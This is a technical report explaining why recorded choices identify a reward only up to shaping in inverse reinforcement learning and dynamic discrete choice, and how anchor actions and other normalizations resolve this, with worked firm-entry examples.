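# Anchor actions and econometric normalizations in deep inverse reinforcement learning

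## Why recorded choices do not determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker wants from a record of what it did, such as the routes drivers took through a city or the years in which a firm sold its goods in some market. The analyst assumes that the decision-maker was pursuing a reward over time and tries to infer that reward. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice (DDC), where "discrete" means that each choice is among finitely many actions and "dynamic" means that the chooser looks ahead.

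Knowing the reward helps predict behaviour when conditions change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of both fields, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has changed so little that past data contain hardly any direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars, then computed what those consumers would do under other taxes. Economists call this method of predicting behaviour from estimated preferences and beliefs structural estimation. Machine-learning researchers more often want the reward so they can train a system on it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference reward with 360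 million parameters to 110 million trips.

Many different rewards lead to exactly the same choices, and recording more choices does not narrow them down. Econometricians resolve this by fixing the payoff of one action in advance, often by setting the payoff of "do nothing" to zero. Deep inverse reinforcement learning methods have used the same approach since 2020, and in that literature the action with the fixed payoff is called the anchor action. An anchor has to supply the information that the choices leave undetermined, and in the standard model the amount missing is known exactly.

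### A firm that can enter or leave a market

In a simple example, a firm decides each year whether to operate in a market. The state s is whatever bears on the decision when the firm makes it, which here is only whether the firm was active last year. The action a is to operate this year or to stay out. The transition probabilities P give the chance of each next state s' given the current state and action. In this example the action fully determines the next state, but transitions would involve chance if the state included demand or rivals. The reward r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, is this year's payoff, meaning profit less an entry cost if the firm was inactive last year. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one year later. The policy π(a|s), which economists call the conditional choice probability, is the probability that the firm takes action a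 in state s.

An analyst can estimate π and P by counting. If every state-action pair keeps recurring, the observed frequencies converge on the true probabilities, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The analyst usually assumes a value for β, and the reward is not recorded.

A firm that looks ahead weighs more than this year's payoff. Write Q(s,a) for the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows it:

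Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s')|s,a]

The expectation E averages over next states according to P. V(s) is the soft value, the expected value of being in state s:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The policy then follows the softmax rule, in which actions with a higher Q are likelier and no action has probability zero:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q and V depend on each other, so one has to solve for them together. When rewards are bounded, exactly one Q solves the equations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this by starting from any guess for Q and applying the equations repeatedly, which multiplies the error by at most β each time.

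Suppose the firm earns 1 a year when it operates, pays 2 to enter, gets nothing when it stays out, and has β = 0.9. Solving the equations gives a soft value of about 10.85 for a firm that was active last year and 9.27 for one that was not. An active firm keeps operating with probability 0.92, and an inactive one enters with probability 0.60.

Economists and machine-learning researchers derive these equations from different assumptions. In DDC the firm always takes the action that is best for it, but each payoff contains a random shock that the firm sees and the analyst does not, such as the resignation of a key manager. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the probability that an action is best is its softmax probability, and the expected value of the best action is V(s). In IRL the decision-maker randomizes on purpose. Each period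 it maximizes its reward plus the entropy of its policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is larger the more evenly it spreads its choices. Giving entropy a weight of one leads to the same softmax and the same V. Kang proves that the two accounts produce the same distribution of states and actions for any given r and β, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from the data. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, call the equivalence a folk theorem and credit Ermon and colleagues (2015) with first observing it. The accounts still differ as psychology, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

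### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Let Φ be any function that attaches a number to each state, and change the reward from r₁ to

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

This change is called shaping. It adds Φ(s) to the reward in the current state s and subtracts the discounted Φ of the next state. The following year, the decision-maker receives the Φ of that next state, which, once discounted, cancels the earlier subtraction. Over a lifetime, only the Φ of the first state remains, and no action can alter it, so shaping should not change behaviour.

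Kang gives the proof for the softmax model. Let Q₁ and V₁ solve the equations for r₁, and try Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s) as the solution for r₂. Adding the same number to every action's Q in a state adds that number to the log-sum, so V₂(s) = V₁(s) + Φ(s). Substituting this into the right-hand side of the Q equation gives

r₂(s,a) + βE[V₂(s')|s,a] = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a] + βE[V₁(s')|s,a] + βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

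The two expectations of Φ cancel, leaving Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s), which is the trial Q₂. The equations have only one solution, so Q₂ is that solution. The policy depends only on Q − V, and Φ(s) cancels in that difference, so r₁ and r₂ give the same policy in every state.

For the firm, let Φ be 1 if it was active last year and 0 if it was not. The shaped reward makes economic sense as a yearly profit of 1.1, an entry cost of 3, and a payment of 1 on leaving the market, perhaps from selling the equipment. The original and shaped rewards appear below, along with a stranger one, the logarithm of the choice probability.

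| Last year | This year | Profit 1, entry cost 2, nothing on leaving | Profit 1.1, entry cost 3, payment of 1 on leaving | Log of the choice probability | Probability under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Operate | 1 | 1.1 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Active | Stay out | 0 | 1 | −2.51 | 0.08 |
| Inactive | Operate | −1 | −1.9 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Inactive | Stay out | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | 0.40 |

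An analyst could not tell from this firm's history, however long, whether it pays 2 to enter and receives nothing when it exits, or pays 3 to enter and recovers 1 when it exits.

The logarithmic reward comes from Rawat and Rust, who use it to show that a reward can fit the choices perfectly without being the true one. Computing it requires only the policy. Under this reward, Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s), and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0 in every state. A firm with this reward therefore has no reason to prefer one future state to another, and any apparent foresight in its choices is already included in the current year's payoffs. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption by treating a demonstrator who plans ahead as if it were myopic.

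### Shaping is the whole of the ambiguity

It would be worse if other, less orderly changes to the reward also left the policy alone. None do. The softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing Q out in full and rearranging yields

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

Now take two rewards r₁ and r₂ that share a policy, the transition probabilities and β. Subtract one equation from the other. The log-probabilities cancel, and

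r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a], with Φ = V₁ − V₂

Two rewards with the same policy therefore differ only by shaping. Cao and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward has that policy as its optimum and v as its soft value. Behaviour in one environment therefore does not constrain V. Their theorem covers finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces over a finite horizon, where the reward can also take any value at states and actions that the decision-maker reaches with probability zero.

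Cao and colleagues measure the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, which are the n values of V. The firm has four rewards and two independent choice probabilities, so two numbers are free. One is harmless, since adding a constant c to Φ in every state adds (1 − β)c to every reward. The other, the payment on leaving, changes what the analyst would conclude about the market.

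Recorded choices would reveal much less about the reward if they involved no random shocks. If the firm always took the action with the highest Q, the record would show which action was best but not by how much. A constant reward would then fit any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. So would a reward of any positive size for the action the firm took and zero for the rest. Under the softmax rule, choice frequencies determine differences in Q, so the frequencies of 0.92 and 0.60 in the example imply differences of 2.42 and 0.42. This extra information depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks (or the assumed taste for entropy), which the record alone does not establish.

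Cao and colleagues also studied the problem numerically, with 10 states, 5 actions, a randomly generated reward and β = 0.95. They gave an optimizer the exact policy and transition probabilities and had it search for a matching reward from six random starting points. Each time, the recovered reward was wrong, even though its policy differed from the true one only on the order of one part in ten thousand. Sampling error cannot be the reason, because the inputs were exact. When they added a second policy, from a decision-maker with the same reward but β = 0.25, the optimizer recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error. A second environment of the right kind can therefore identify the reward up to a constant when a single one does not, though analysts of historical data seldom get to choose their environments.

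### How two fields met the problem

Economists encountered this ambiguity when estimating rewards from recorded choices. In 1987 John Rust published a model of when to replace a bus engine, which extended Daniel McFadden's logit model of one-off choices to choices with later consequences. Rust's method searches over the parameters of a reward formula. It solves for Q at each trial value and keeps the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. A formula with few parameters can hide the ambiguity, because choosing that formula rules out most shaped versions of a reward.

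V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller brought the gap into the open in 1993, while looking for a way to avoid all that solving. They read the Q-function backwards from the choice probabilities. In the softmax case the inversion is one line:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The right-hand side contains only differences between actions in the same state, so the level of Q in each state is again the one free number per state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, built on this work and derived exactly how far the model falls short of identification. Kang credits them with the general form of the standard remedy, which is to fix the payoff of one action in every state. The policy, P and β then determine all the other payoffs.

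In machine learning, the same algebra first appeared as a useful result for designing rewards. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a designer can add hints to a reward through shaping without changing which behaviour is optimal. They write the shaping term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary. They also showed that any other addition may lead to suboptimal behaviour unless one assumes more about the environment. The freedom that helps a designer makes it hard for an analyst to tell which reward produced the behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that the results also differ in scope. Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes are safe in every environment for an agent that does not randomize, whereas the converse above concerns one given environment and a softmax policy.

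One early response in IRL was to let the reward depend only on the state, as in adversarial IRL, a 2017 method by Justin Fu and colleagues. That restriction may be reasonable for some robotics tasks, but it rules out the entering firm's choices. If this year's payoff did not depend on the action, operating would differ from staying out only in the state it led to, and that state does not depend on whether the firm is already active. Active and inactive firms would then operate equally often, but active firms operate with probability 0.92 and inactive firms with probability 0.60.

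When Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterized the full reward ambiguity in entropy-regularized IRL in 2021, they cited 1970s economists such as Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, but none of the DDC papers. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a rediscovery of Magnac and Thesmar's condition. The econometric remedy had already been used in IRL by Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), whose *Deep PQR* assumes that the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state. *Deep PQR* calls this the anchor action and gives not selling a good or not entering a market as natural examples, with a reward of zero. It cites Hotz and Miller for expressing rewards in terms of policies.

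Opinions differ on how harmful the assumption is. Kang calls it a normalization and not a restriction, which is right as far as fitting the recorded choices goes, because every policy can be reproduced by some reward that assigns zero to the anchor action. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards even when the fit is perfect. For the firm, setting the payoff of staying out to zero in both states selects the reward with an entry cost of 2. If firms in that market actually sell their equipment when they leave, the entry cost is 3, and the error cannot be detected from their choices.

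## Computing the reward once one action's payoff is fixed

Recorded choices determine the reward only up to one unknown number per state, the soft value V(s). Knowing an anchor action's payoff in every state is enough to determine these values. Suppose the analyst knows the policy π, the transition probabilities P, the discount factor β and the payoff r(s,a₀) of an anchor action a₀ in every state. If the decision-maker takes the anchor with positive probability in every state, only one reward function is consistent with this information, and the analyst can calculate it directly, without searching over candidate rewards.

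Magnac and Thesmar proved a two-period version, in which the analyst fixes the anchor's payoff in the first period and its value in the second. Fixing only the final value is not enough, because the analyst needs an assumption about the anchor in every period. The proof below covers infinitely many periods. It follows Kang, who sets the anchor's payoff to zero, and econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a software documentation page that allows any known payoff.

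### From choice probabilities to rewards

Hotz and Miller's inversion gives each action's Q relative to the anchor's:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)

If the analyst knew the anchor's Q in some state, every other action's Q in that state would follow by addition.

There are two ways to write the anchor's Q. The softmax rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). The definition of Q, which both fields call the Bellman equation, gives Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + βE[V(s')|s,a₀]. Setting the two equal and rearranging yields

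V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + βE[V(s')|s,a₀]

V is the only unknown here. Each state gives one such linear equation, whereas the original equation for V contains a logarithm of a sum of exponentials and all the unknown rewards.

The equations have only one solution. Suppose V and W both solved them. Subtracting one set from the other removes the payoff and the logarithm, and leaves

V(s) − W(s) = βE[V(s') − W(s')|s,a₀]

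An average cannot be larger than the largest value it averages, so the largest gap between V and W is at most β times itself. Since β is below 1, the gap must be zero. The right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two guesses for V reduces the largest gap between them to at most β times its previous size. Applying it repeatedly to any guess therefore converges on the solution, as it did for Q.

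With V in hand, the anchor's Q is V(s) + log π(a₀|s), the probability ratios give Q for the other actions, and the Bellman equation gives their rewards:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

That completes the proof. At the anchor, where the analyst already knows the reward, the Bellman equation restricts V. At every other action, the reward can take whatever value balances the equation, so the equation simply gives a formula for r. Kang and colleagues therefore state the theorem with two conditions on Q, that it reproduce the choice probabilities and that it satisfy the Bellman equation at the anchor action, and only one Q meets both.

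For finitely many states the whole calculation fits in two lines of matrix algebra. Let P₀ and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities under the anchor and under action a, let I be the identity matrix, and stack the values for all states into columns. Then

V = (I − βP₀)⁻¹(r₀ − log π₀)

r_a = log π_a + (I − βP_a)V

Every other payoff is thus a matrix times the anchor's payoff, plus a constant, as *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) sets out. The matrix, (I − βP_a)(I − βP₀)⁻¹, depends on the transitions and β but not on the choices. An analyst can therefore calculate how much the results depend on the assumed anchor payoff before looking at the choices.

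*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) uses the same matrix form but treats β as unknown. With n states, the model then needs n + 1 more restrictions for identification. The anchor supplies n, and assuming a value for β supplies the last.

Their version also shows that the −log π term is specific to the Gumbel distribution. For other shock distributions, a different function of the choice probabilities replaces it, and the rest of the argument still holds. They also keep the Gumbel shocks' natural mean of about 0.577, whereas the equations above centre the shocks on zero. Keeping that mean raises every V by 0.577/(1 − β), or 5.77 when β = 0.9, but does not change the rewards. Two programs can therefore produce quite different values of V but the same reward from the same data.

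### Why the anchor's log-probability acts as a reward

The equation for V has the form of a Bellman equation for a simpler problem, which Geng and colleagues describe as a decision process with a single available action. The decision-maker takes a₀ every period, the state moves according to P under a₀, and the reward each period is r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). Because there is no choice of action, V is the discounted sum of these rewards.

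The term −log π(a₀|s) compensates for the missing options, so a decision-maker with a single option can have the same value as one with many. By the softmax rule, the term equals V(s) − Q(s,a₀), the gain from choosing freely this period instead of having to take the anchor. This gain is close to zero if the decision-maker would nearly always take the anchor anyway. It is 0.69 if the decision-maker takes the anchor half the time, and 1.61 if it does so one time in five.

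In the economists' account, Rawat and Rust note, −log π(a|s) is the average random shock to action a when the decision-maker chooses it. A firm that seldom stays out of a market does so only when something has made staying out unusually attractive that year, so the average shock in those years is large. With Gumbel shocks, the expected value of the best action, including its shock, is the same whichever action turns out to be best, so Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every a. The analyst can therefore calculate the firm's value along a hypothetical path on which it takes the anchor every year, even if it never actually does so, provided each year's payoff includes the average shock that would have led it to choose the anchor.

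Any action would satisfy an equation of this kind. The anchor is useful because its payoff is the one the analyst knows.

The calculation uses transition probabilities under the anchor to find V, and those under the other actions only at the last step. It also requires the probability of choosing the anchor in every state reachable by repeatedly taking the anchor. Kang's proof requires that probability to stay above some positive constant, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many actions and Q is bounded. Rarely chosen anchors can still cause problems, because a small error in a low probability can change its logarithm substantially. Mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.02 changes the logarithm by 0.69, as much as mistaking 0.5 for 1.

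### A firm outside or inside a market

Suppose a firm is in state 1 when it is outside a market and in state 2 when it is inside. From either state, the action "out" leads to state 1 and the action "in" leads to state 2. A firm outside the market stays out with probability 0.5, and a firm inside leaves with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9. The anchor action is "out", which has a reward of 0 in both states.

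Start with state 1, where taking the anchor leads back to state 1:

V(1) = −log 0.5 + 0.9V(1), so V(1) = 0.693/0.1 = 6.93

In state 2 the anchor also leads to state 1:

V(2) = −log 0.2 + 0.9V(1) = 1.609 + 6.238 = 7.85

Since "out" pays nothing and leads to state 1 from both states, its Q is 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.24 in both. The probability ratios then give Q for "in":

Q(1,in) = 6.24 + log(0.5/0.5) = 6.24

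Q(2,in) = 6.24 + log(0.8/0.2) = 7.62

Choosing "in" leads to state 2, which is worth 0.9 × 7.85 = 7.06 after discounting. Subtracting that leaves the immediate rewards.

| State | Probability of "out" | −log of that probability | V | Q of "out" | Q of "in" | Reward of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, outside | 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.93 | 6.24 | 6.24 | −0.82 |
| 2, inside | 0.2 | 1.61 | 7.85 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 0.56 |

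Entering costs the firm 0.82 in its first year, net of anything it earns that year, and each later year in the market brings a profit of 0.56. If the firm also earns 0.56 in its first year, the entry fee is 1.39.

We can check the result by solving the firm's problem from scratch, using only the four rewards and β. If we start with V = 0 in both states, the first round gives the behaviour of a firm that ignores the future, which stays out with probability 0.70 when outside and leaves with probability 0.36 when inside. These probabilities fall to 0.56 and 0.24 in the second round and 0.52 and 0.21 in the third, then settle at 0.50 and 0.20, matching the data. This confirms the arithmetic but cannot test the assumption that "out" pays zero.

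Magnac and Thesmar have a result that explains where the −0.82 comes from. Compare two plans for a firm that is now outside: enter this year and leave the next, or stay out both years. Either way the firm is outside again afterwards, so the plans differ only in what they pay along the way:

r(1,in) + 0.9r(2,out) − [r(1,out) + 0.9r(1,out)]

They show that once the analyst has fixed β and the shock distribution, the choices determine a difference of this kind without an anchor. Here the difference is −0.82, the cost of entering the market and leaving after one year. The anchor divides that cost between entry and exit. Setting both payoffs of "out" to zero assigns all of it to entry.

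This difference is also the same under the two candidate rewards for the firm in the previous section. A one-year visit costs the firm 1 under both, since −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 with the entry cost of 2 and −1.9 + 0.9 × 1 = −1 with the entry cost of 3.

### Why log-odds are not rewards

The log-odds of "in" against "out" are log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for a firm outside the market and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for one inside. Even though "out" pays zero, these numbers are not the rewards of "in", because they also include the difference in expected future value between the two actions.

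The log-odds are differences in Q, and Q includes the future:

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = r(s,a) − r(s,a₀) + β(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,a₀])

In the example, a firm that chooses "in" starts next year inside the market instead of outside. That advantage is worth 0.9 × (7.85 − 6.93) = 0.82, whether the firm is in or out now. Treating the log-odds as rewards counts this advantage as part of the current year's reward, so both rewards come out 0.82 too high. Entry appears to cost nothing, and the yearly profit appears to be 1.39 when it is 0.56.

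We can see the mistake by putting the misread rewards back into the model with β = 0.9. The firm would then count the advantage of being in the market twice, so it would enter with probability 0.74 and stay in with probability 0.92, compared with 0.50 and 0.80 in the data.

The shortcut is correct when β = 0, because the future then has no weight, and when actions do not affect the next state, because the two expectations are then equal. Otherwise it is correct only by coincidence, for instance if all states have the same value. Geng and colleagues argue that the original maximum-entropy IRL in effect makes this mistake, because it treats Q as the reward.

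The log-odds are easy to confuse with the previous section's logarithmic reward, log π(a|s), which does reproduce the policy at any β. Subtracting log π(a₀|s) from every action's reward in state s turns this reward into the log-odds and makes the anchor's reward zero. But adding a number to all the rewards in a state changes how attractive that state is to reach, which changes earlier choices. Shaping offsets that change with its discounted term. Solving the anchor equation means finding the one shaping of log π that gives the anchor its known payoff, and V is the shaping function.

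An analyst who believed the firm was myopic would set β to 0 and use the log-odds as rewards, which would fit the choices perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the observation that, for every dynamic model of this kind, a static model makes the same predictions about the recorded choices. So the theorem gives one reward for each assumed β, and the choices do not determine which β is right. In the example, V(2) − V(1) is 0.92 at every β, so the reward is −0.92β for entering and 1.39 − 0.92β for staying in.

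| Assumed β | V(1) | V(2) | Reward of entering | Reward of staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.30 | −0.46 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | 7.85 | −0.82 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 69.31 | 70.23 | −0.91 | 0.48 |

According to Hao and colleagues, most applied studies fix β between 0.9 and 0.99, and these rewards change little over that range. Studies that estimate β often find lower values. Assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, Hao and colleagues put β between 0.68 and 0.85 for one group of Iowa farmers. With β in that range, the example firm's first-year loss on entry would be between 0.62 and 0.78.

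## Choosing which action to fix, or another normalization

The algebra works whichever action has the known payoff, so the analyst cannot use the recorded choices to pick one and has to rely on knowledge of the setting. Some normalizations fix an average payoff or the value of an end state instead, and a few methods avoid anchors by restricting the reward or using a second set of choices.

### Fixing one payoff in each state

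The usual anchor is a single action that pays nothing in any state:

r(s,a₀) = 0 for every s

The assumption that the anchor action has the same reward in every state matters more than the assumption that this reward is zero. If the reward is actually an unknown constant c, an analyst who assumes zero will estimate every reward too low by c and every V too low by c/(1 − β), but adding a constant to all rewards does not change any choice.

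Geng and colleagues studied 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city-pair markets to enter, and used not entering as the anchor action. An airline that stays out of the Denver–Chicago market earns nothing there no matter how many rivals fly the route, so it is plausible that staying out has a constant payoff. This assumption is less plausible if staying out frees an aircraft for another route, because the payoff then includes that route's profit, which varies.

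If the anchor's payoff does vary, the analyst may still know it:

r(s,a₀) = g(s), with g known

For example, a mining company that closes a site may have to pay to restore the land, at a price the regulator publishes. Here g is zero for a company with no mine and minus the restoration cost for a company with one.

Such payoffs are usually measured in money, but the model's rewards are not. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that choices do not separately determine the scale of the reward and the scale of the randomness, so analysts set the scale of the randomness to one. A restoration bill in dollars must therefore be converted to the model's units before it can enter the equations, and finding the conversion rate requires another payoff known in dollars. A payoff of zero needs no conversion,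 which is a practical reason to prefer it.

The anchor can also be a different action in different states:

r(s,a_s) = g(s)

Both Kang and econirl let the anchor vary in this way. A varying anchor helps when no single action is available everywhere, or when an action has a known payoff in only some states. For example, a firm outside a market plausibly gets nothing by staying out. For a firm already inside, the analyst may not know what it would be paid on leaving, but can see from its accounts what it earns by operating. The analyst can then anchor on "out" in the first state and "in" in the second.

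The table applies these normalizations to the firm from the previous section, which stays out with probability 0.5 when outside, leaves with probability 0.2 when inside, and has β = 0.9. All four rows reproduce those choice probabilities exactly.

| What the analyst fixes | Outside: stay out | Outside: enter | Inside: leave | Inside: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Out" pays 0 in both states | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.56 |
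| "Out" pays 0 outside, and leaving costs 0.30 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| "Out" pays 0 outside, and operating pays 0.60 inside | 0 | −1.17 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| The two payoffs in each state average 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.59 | 0.59 |

The third row depends heavily on the accounts. Its yearly profit is only 0.04 higher than the first row's, but it implies a payment of 0.38 on leaving. This is because a firm that stays collects the extra profit every year, and at β = 0.9 a perpetual yearly amount is worth ten times as much as a single payment of the same size. An anchor that keeps the decision-maker in the same state therefore needs a more accurate payoff than one that moves it elsewhere.

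### Fixing an average

The last row of the table has no anchor action. It comes from a more general normalization by van der Laan and colleagues, who fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The weights ν(a|s) are the action probabilities of a reference policy that the analyst chooses. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, and equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

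The calculation hardly changes. Averaging the reward equation r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a] over ν and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) + Σₐ ν(a|s) (−log π(a|s) + βE[V(s')|s,a])

This is the anchor equation with averages over actions in place of the anchor's terms. It has one solution for the same reason as before, and the reward follows from V.

Fixing the average reward across actions is credible when someone has measured that average. Suppose a delivery platform once assigned its riders to waiting zones at random and recorded their average net earnings for each hour of the day. An analyst studying riders who choose their own zones can set ν to the assignment probabilities and g to the average earnings, even if nobody kept the figures for each zone. Random assignment matters because riders who choose for themselves go where conditions happen to be good that day, so their average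 earnings would include favourable shocks that are not part of r.

Sum-to-zero weights treat all actions alike, which is convenient when no action stands out, but it is hard to think of a decision-maker whose payoffs satisfy this constraint. For the example firm, the weights imply a payoff of −0.59 for leaving the market and 0.10 for staying out, and nothing about the market suggests either value.

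Van der Laan and colleagues also cover cases where the analyst knows a reference policy's total value, h(s), but not its reward in each period. Setting g(s) = h(s) − βΣₐ ν(a|s)E[h(s')|s,a] gives the same kind of condition. This might suit a firm with a standing offer from a contractor to run its plant for a fixed sum, if the sum reflects the value of a known routine.

### An exit that ends the problem

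Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied readers on a serialized fiction platform, using 15 months of reading and payment records. After each episode a reader can go on, at some cost in money or delay, or give up the series. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation of a software version of their method, gives the two conditions they impose. In this report's notation they are

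r(s,exit) = 0 for every s, and V(s_end) = 0

where s_end is an absorbing state, one that a reader enters on leaving and never leaves again. The second condition fills a gap in the first. Nobody can exit from the end state, so the exit action cannot serve as an anchor there, and the analyst fixes its value directly.

With both conditions the anchor equation needs no solving. Exit pays nothing now and nothing later, so

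V(s) = −log π(exit|s)

The value of being at some point in a series can be read straight off the share of readers who give up there. The reward for any other action that leads to a further episode is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log π(exit|s) + βE[log π(exit|s')|s,a]

Suppose 60 per cent of readers go on after a weak episode and 40 per cent quit, while only 10 per cent quit after the next one. With β = 0.9 per episode, the immediate reward for going on is log(0.6/0.4) − 0.9 × 2.30 = −1.67. Most readers continue for what comes next, even though the immediate reward is negative.

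This works only if leaving is permanent. If a reader comes back a month later, leaving was not an end state, and its value included the chance of returning. Exit must also be worth zero at every episode, so a reader who quits on a cliffhanger must feel no worse about it than one who quits at a natural break. That seems doubtful for some readers, but the assumption is still easier to defend than fixing the value of reading at zero.

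Readers on such platforms can often wait for free access too. In econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, a synthetic test case, waiting keeps the reader's place and carries no penalty. An analyst who also set the reward for waiting to zero would fix more payoffs than the model needs, and the choices could then be inconsistent with those payoffs, which cannot happen with a single anchor. But Lee and colleagues include delay among the things readers weigh, so real readers may well dislike waiting.

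### Letting the reward depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), Fu and colleagues' method, needs no known payoff. It trains a classifier to distinguish the recorded transitions from those of a simulated policy, while the simulated policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier gives each transition a score with a fixed structure:

f(s,s') = r̂(s) + βh(s') − h(s)

The r̂ part is meant to be the reward, and the h part is meant to absorb any shaping. The key restriction is that r̂ depends only on the state.

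Kang sets out when the method recovers the true reward. Suppose training has reached an exact equilibrium, so that the classifier can no longer tell the two sources apart. The score then equals log π(a|s). If the true reward also depends only on the state, and each action leads to one certain next state, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + βV(s') − V(s). Subtracting this from the score and writing Δ for h − V gives

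r̂(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − βΔ(s')

The left side does not depend on the action, so if two actions in some state lead to different next states, Δ must be equal at those two next states. If links between all such pairs connect every state to every other, directly or through other states, then Δ is a constant c everywhere. The recovered reward is then r(s) + (1 − β)c, which is the true reward plus a constant.

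The links can fail, for example, when a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move changes the colour of its square, so all the squares it can reach from a given square have the same colour, and no link joins a white square to a black one. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square then doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because it lands on white every second step whatever it does. Letting the robot stand still would solve the problem, since it could then reach both colours from a white square.

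Random transitions cause two further difficulties. The score depends on the next state that actually occurred, but log π(a|s) does not, so in general no choice of r̂ and h can make them equal. Later variants repair this by using the expected value of h(s') under a model of the transitions. Even then, Kang shows, the most one can conclude is

r̂(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − βE[Δ(s')|s,a] for every action a

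Now Δ only needs to have the same expected value under every action, which is possible without being constant. For example, a gambler in every state chooses between a safe option, which always leads to a middling state, and a risky one, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal chances. Adding 1 to the reward of the good state and subtracting 1 from that of the bad state averages to zero under both options, so the gambler's choices stay the same and no method can detect the change from those choices. Recovery requires transitions under which only a constant Δ has the same expected value for every action in every state.

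The restriction is most plausible when the goal is to move a body to some location and the motor commands used matter little. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned a new crawling gait, while a policy from an adversarial method that does not separate out the shaping failed completely.

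An analyst cannot combine a zero anchor with a reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward is the same for every action, so fixing the anchor action's reward at zero makes the reward zero for all actions. Geng and colleagues therefore warn that their anchor method may not perform well when rewards depend only on the state.

### Observing the same reward under two conditions

The other way to avoid an anchor is to add a second set of choices, as Cao and colleagues did in their numerical experiment with a second discount factor. They prove that a sufficiently different environment can serve as well. To see what "sufficiently" involves, write the reward equation once for each policy and set the two equal:

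log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − β₁E₁[V₁(s')|s,a] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − β₂E₂[V₂(s')|s,a]

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because a constant can be added to every reward. The two policies determine the reward up to this constant if the equations leave no other freedom, meaning that their rank is 2n − 1. The rank will usually be lower if the second environment differs from the first only in a few remote states.

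When only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. Constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value, in every state, is the same under all actions. The expected-value form of AIRL requires the same condition when transitions are random, and the gambler above fails it here too. Equivalently, the actions must shift the next-state probabilities in enough different ways that subtracting one action's transition table from each of the others and stacking the differences gives a matrix of rank n − 1.

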